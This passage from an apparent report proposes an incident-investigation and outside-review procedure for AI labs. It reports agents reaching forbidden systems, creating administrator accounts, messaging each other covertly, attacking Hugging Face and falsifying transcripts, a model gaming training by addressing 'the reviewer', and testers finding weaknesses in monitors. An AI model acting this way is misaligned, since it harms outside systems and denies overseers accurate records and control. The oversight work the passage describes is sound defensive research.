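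Anthropic's statement was arguably true, but it gave readers a more reassuring impression than Anthropic's evidence supported. Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed. The public still cannot check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it. METR reported that most, but not all, of its staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. A single verdict would have concealed this disagreement.

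METR also tests companies' monitors directly. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR reported in October that its staff and Redwood's also found new weaknesses in a similar exercise at OpenAI. These tests depend less on judgement than a review of motives does, because testers can see whether an attack got past the monitor.

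### Who may see, publish and stop

Since October 2026, outsiders have begun working inside the companies for longer periods. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. It also wrote that evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

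OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on project scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication delays. The projects are narrower than METR's role at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

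Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This partly makes up for the shortfall, because readers will at least know which questions Apollo could not investigate.

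| Reviewers | What they can see | Publication and veto | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maternal death enquiries | Notes on every death | They publish, and hospitals have no veto | None |
| Trial monitoring committees | Results by treatment group, which the sponsor does not see | They normally advise in private | They recommend stopping, and the sponsor decides |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Data that OpenAI supplied, within set dates and questions | They published, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public | None |
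| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | About what an employee can | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require some redactions | None announced |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, since November 2026 | What the agreed scope covers | They publish, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | None announced |

Among these reviewers, only the trial committee has a formal role in deciding whether the work continues. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. It proposes that they test specific safety claims the developer has made. A negative finding would then be harder to ignore, because the developer would have to withdraw the claim or explain why it still holds.

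A more basic objection is that METR is the wrong organisation to check Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that its personal ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees.

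METR's criticism of the August risk report, published after Gyges wrote, is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But a reviewer can criticise a company's wording and still hesitate over a finding that would end the relationship, and nobody has yet seen METR in that position. Better reviewers also could not solve the lack of authority. MBRRACE-UK's reviewers know many obstetricians too, but no hospital can end the enquiries because it disliked a report.

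METR's investigation of Anthropic's own incidents will be a harder test than the risk reports. An agreement that Anthropic announced in September lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. METR's list of publications up to November 5 includes nothing about the incidents, but this is weak evidence that METR has published nothing, because the list also omits its August report on the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can already check part of Anthropic's account because the company has released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident.

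## A procedure for AI evaluation and monitoring teams

The proposed procedure has nine steps and combines the thresholds, investigation triggers and outside reviews described in earlier sections. Something like each step already exists, but no published study has tested them together on AI systems.

| Step | Where something like it exists | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Written case definitions | Disease surveillance | Whether different readers apply them to transcripts in the same way |
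| Events that open an investigation at a count of one | OpenAI is drafting a list of behaviours that staff must escalate | Whether the list can stay short |
| Thresholds for everything else | Disease and hospital surveillance | Reliable thresholds for AI agents |
| Saving evidence before interpreting it | OpenAI saved Artifactory's storage on July 5 | Keeping records of routine runs for a year |
| Authority to pause a test | OpenAI's 30-minute rule and Anthropic's automatic block | Giving it to someone independent of the test |
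| Rival explanations with written predictions | Published experiments on models | Doing this days before a release |
| A standard for closing a case | Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings | "Unexplained" as a verdict with consequences |
| Outside review | METR at Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | A random sample of closed cases |
| A register that reopens cases | The Joint Commission's comparison of hospital deaths | Automatic reopening |

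### Opening a case

A case definition should describe what an agent did, not why. For example, "The agent sent a request to an address outside its written scope" is usable, but "The agent tried to escape" isn't, because a colleague who suspects a harness fault can reply that the agent wasn't trying to. METR (2026) grades incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its user's intentions and by what it did to avoid detection. These criteria measure severity well, but a team can't establish whether the agent acted knowingly until it has investigated.

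The definition also needs a written scope to refer to. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic now asks outside testers to list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt. It also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies when a claim about the environment turns out to be false, as happened in all four incidents. Before adopting a definition, two people could apply it separately to the same 50 transcripts, and rewrite it if they disagree about more than two or three of them.

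Five events would open an investigation after a single occurrence, whatever anyone thinks caused them:

- An agent reaches a system outside its written scope.
- An agent obtains credentials or access rights that nobody gave it.
- Agents in separate runs exchange messages through a channel that nobody set up for them.
- An agent alters or deletes a log, a transcript or part of a monitor.
- Someone outside the company reports that one of its agents has interfered with their systems.

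If a harness bug makes one of these events common, the team should repair the harness and leave the event on the list. Someone outside the team should have to sign any change to the list.

The team charts milder events, such as refusals and deleted files, along with attempts that a control blocks, using thresholds tuned to its own data. According to OpenAI, on May 8, 2026, an agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch files from outside, and other agents succeeded 18 days later. One failed attempt might not have crossed a threshold, but a chart would have shown whether more followed.

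### Saving evidence and pausing the test

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that a company spend the first six hours securing evidence, before its preferred explanation becomes the official account. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the transcript and snapshots of the file system as the minimum evidence to save. To rerun the agent, investigators will also need the exact model version, the prompt and the harness.

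OpenAI's response to the July outage shows why saving data comes first. Staff saved a copy of Artifactory's storage before they rebuilt the service, and the rebuild wiped the message board. Without that copy, OpenAI would probably have lost much of the record of its agents' messages to each other.

Teams also need to protect the records from the agents, because some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their transcripts. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat their tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. One simple protection is a second record that the agent can't write to, such as a log kept at the network gateway. A company should also keep records of ordinary runs, because it may not learn which ones matter until months later, as when Anthropic discovered its January incident in August.

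A duty officer should be able to stop a single test without asking permission, and should not own the test or report to anyone who does. The owner can request a restart, but someone else has to approve it. OpenAI has not said whether the people who can stop or restart a run under its new rules will be independent of the test.

A company can act on an anomaly before anyone is harmed. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its training, so it discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

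### Explaining and closing the case

Before running any tests, the investigators write down at least two explanations and what each predicts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes of incidents into three groups: system-related (such as dangerous training data), contextual (such as malicious instructions planted in a web page) and cognitive (such as misunderstanding a request). The explanations should come from at least two of these groups, so that a team can't offer two kinds of harness fault as rivals. At least one should involve the agent knowingly breaking a rule. A colleague who hasn't heard the team's favourite explanation should help write the alternatives.

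The team may close a case as benign only if all of these are true:

- The explanation covers every part of the event, including what the agent did after the first fault.
- Changing the supposed cause changed the behaviour in reruns.
- A result that the alarming explanation predicted did not appear.
- The conclusion does not depend on the model's own account of itself.

A finding of misalignment has to meet the same standard, with the benign explanation as the rival.

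If neither explanation meets the standard, the verdict is "unexplained". This spares the team from choosing the least implausible explanation, but it could also become an excuse to drop the case. To prevent that, the company should guard against the worst explanation that its tests have not ruled out, and whoever approves the release should acknowledge the case in writing. Xiyue also recommends that reports rank the explanations, give a confidence level for each conclusion, list missing evidence and record any disagreement among the investigators.

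### Outside review and the register

Outsiders would review every serious case and a random sample of the closed ones, which they should draw themselves. Two of them should read each case separately, without seeing the verdict.

A company has to commit to this in advance because nobody can currently force it to. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. As far as they know, everyone who has examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Until one exists, a company can sign a contract that settles the reviewers' access before an incident occurs.

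The register lists every closed case with searchable tags for the model, the tools, the obstacle and the accepted explanation. The team reopens cases if three within 90 days share an unusual tag, or if new evidence undermines an explanation used to close other cases. Those numbers are a starting guess, and a team should adjust them once it knows how often cases share an unusual tag by chance.

In 2026, a tag for tasks that the agent could not complete as set would have been especially useful. The agent that attacked Artifactory on May 8 had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. The agent that left the first message four days later also needed a file it couldn't reach. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the attack on Hugging Face. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed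 on the message board during the attack. Part of that gap is to be expected, because an agent that has solved its task has less reason to ask for help.

Several of the Claude incidents also began when an agent couldn't reach its target. A team that saw only one of these cases could reasonably blame a broken task, but together the cases suggest that blocked agents tend to look for a way out. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable before running it. A register could also cover several companies. METR's collection of incidents does this by combining public reports, companies' private reports and METR's own tests.

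### A specimen case form

This form records the invented agent that fetched a missing library nine days before a release. All the numbers are invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and times | Case 14. Agent sent the request on Monday at 02:10. Monitor flagged it at 09:05. Case opened at 09:20 |
| What happened, without interpretation | In run 131 of 200, a program library was missing. The agent sent one request to an outside address, received a file and passed the test |
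| Reason for opening | The agent reached a system outside its written scope |
| Pause | The duty officer paused this test at 09:30. Other tests continue |
| Evidence saved by 09:50 | Transcript, file snapshot, model version, prompt, harness, gateway log |
| Explanation A | The agent took the address for a permitted service. Prediction: a plain ban on outside connections ends the requests |
| Explanation B | The agent knew that the network was off limits. Prediction: some requests continue under the ban |
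| Predictions signed | 11:40, before any reruns |
| Tests | 200 reruns with each wording, from the point where the library was missing, with simulated replies. Original wording: 58 requests. Plain ban: 9 requests |
| Still unexplained | The 9 requests under the ban |
| Verdict | Unexplained. Investigator 1: careless reading, 60% confident. Investigator 2: knowing evasion, 55% confident |
| Consequences | The pass does not count. Engineers close the route. The release manager acknowledges the case in writing |
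| Outside review | Yes, because knowing evasion is still plausible |
| Register tags | Missing file, outside download, task blocked |

The requests fell from 29% of reruns to 4.5%, so the ambiguous prompt caused most of them. A team in a hurry could close the investigation there. The line for what is still unexplained makes it harder to forget the nine reruns in which the agent read a clear ban and sent the request anyway.

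### Replaying the alert of June 27

On June 27, OpenAI's responders saw the message board and saw agents reaching other parts of the network. Both events are on the single-event list, so the procedure would have required opening a case immediately. The duty officer would have paused the test while the explanation "This is a hacking test" was being checked.

Saving the evidence on June 27 might have exposed the takeover of Artifactory. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents had created two administrator accounts the evening before, one with a name ending in "-admin". Anyone who saved the list of accounts would have had a good chance of noticing them, eight days before responders did. A pause would also have come before June 29, when agents are first confirmed to have run commands through plugins they had installed in Artifactory.

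The register might not have connected the alert to the May sighting of the message board, because the team that saw the board might have considered it a curiosity and not filed a case.

The team might also have closed the case too early, as OpenAI's response to the July outage suggests. Staff fixed the flaw they had found and restarted the tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again on July 8. Fixing the flaw should have ended the attempts if the agents had merely come across an open route, but not if they look for any way out when they are stuck. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory on July 6, less than 12 hours after it came online. The timeline doesn't specify who made them or whether anybody noticed at the time. Under the closing standard, someone would have had to look for such attempts before approving the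 restart.

### Replaying Anthropic's explanation of July 30

Anthropic already took many of the steps in the procedure. It stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it began searching, contacted the affected organisations four days later, was discussing an outside review with METR, and described its account as provisional. Following the procedure would mainly have changed what Anthropic said about the cause.

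Investigators who checked a register would have had to consider that Claude had argued itself into continuing, as well as that the prompt had misinformed it. The register would have included milder forms of the same behaviour, which Anthropic had described in system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a business test after calling it unethical, and Mythos Preview had taken reckless steps such as searching for users' credentials.

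They could then have started with the test that takes the least work, in which fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged each piece of evidence separately. It needs no simulated environment, so they might have finished it in the six days between finding the incidents and publishing. The reruns with edited evidence would probably have taken longer.

The closing standard would also have ruled out a benign verdict based mostly on what the models had written about their own beliefs. On July 30, the right verdict was "unexplained". Anthropic could have published the same facts on the same day and left out its judgement that the incidents were closer to a harness failure. According to The Decoder, METR's proposal allows for this because a narrow first investigation can establish basic facts before a full one is finished. But a company may find "unexplained" much harder to publish than "harness failure",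 and the procedure can't change that.

The procedure might still have missed the fourth incident. It starts when someone notices an event, and Anthropic didn't know that those runs had internet access. A review of closed cases wouldn't have helped either, because nobody had opened a case. A gateway log of outgoing connections would have been more likely to reveal the incident, but the outside firm that built the exercises would probably have had to keep it.

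### The workload for an invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory does 50,000 runs a week and its monitors flag 1,000 of them. That 2% rate is about the same as in the first pass of Anthropic's wide search. An AI reviewer discards 900 of the flags, and people read the other 100. Each investigator has 30 hours a week for this work.

| Task | Number per week | Hours each | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
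| Reading flags that the AI reviewer passes on | 100 | 0.17 | 17 |
| Rereading a random sample of discarded flags | 50 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Short checks | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Controlled investigations | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Full investigations | 0.1 | 300 | 30 |
| Second look at a sample of closed cases | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Keeping the register | | | 5 |
| Total | | | 134 |

The laboratory needs about four and a half investigators. If it gave all 100 flags a controlled investigation, it would need 67.

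In a short check, one person confirms what happened and looks for an obvious cause. A controlled investigation also considers rival explanations and includes reruns. It is required for every event on the single-event list and whenever a short check leaves real doubt. A full investigation brings in outsiders. It follows tampering with records, harm to someone outside the company, or a controlled investigation that leaves knowing misconduct plausible. Anyone can move a case up a level, but moving one down requires a second signature.

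The averages hide a staff shortage during full investigations. If two investigators spend five weeks on one, the other three have 90 hours a week for 104 hours of work. The laboratory should hire a sixth investigator or decide beforehand what can wait. The workload also depends heavily on the single-event list. If it led to ten controlled investigations a week instead of two, it would add 160 hours a week, more than doubling the workload. If the investigators still can't keep up, the laboratory should run fewer tests, because overloaded reviewers will start dismissing flags to clear the queue.

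Compute is a smaller problem. Two investigations with 400 reruns each would add 1.6% to the week's runs, although long reruns use more compute than short ones.

The AI reviewer is the weakest part of this plan. Each quarter, people would reread 650 of the 11,700 flags it discarded. If they found no mistakes, they could rule out only an error rate above about 0.5%, so the reviewer could still have wrongly discarded up to about 50 flags. Investigators can reduce this risk by sending every event on the single-event list straight to a person.

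### How to tell that it has become paperwork

A one-page form is easy to fill in badly. An AI team could copy its last form, invent a weak rival explanation, and quickly reach the verdict it wanted.

Several signs would show that this had happened. One is that the team never rejects its first explanation. Even if first explanations are right 90% of the time, the chance that 50 independent ones are all right is only 0.5%. Another is that the team opens fewer cases per 1,000 runs in the weeks before a release. Employees may also stop reporting oddities because each report creates work, or the team may respond to nearly every case by adding a sentence to a prompt.

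A team that knows about these measures can manipulate them, so outsiders should also plant cases whose causes they know. They could use pairs of look-alike cases, such as the misdirected payments described earlier, in which only one agent misbehaves on purpose. An investigator who guessed would pick the right agent in at least 8 of 10 pairs only about 5% of the time. If investigators who follow every step do no better than guessing, the forms are not helping them find causes.

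After a year, the company should list the pauses, verdicts and releases that each step changed. It can drop a step that changed nothing, unless that step, like saving evidence, is meant for rare emergencies.
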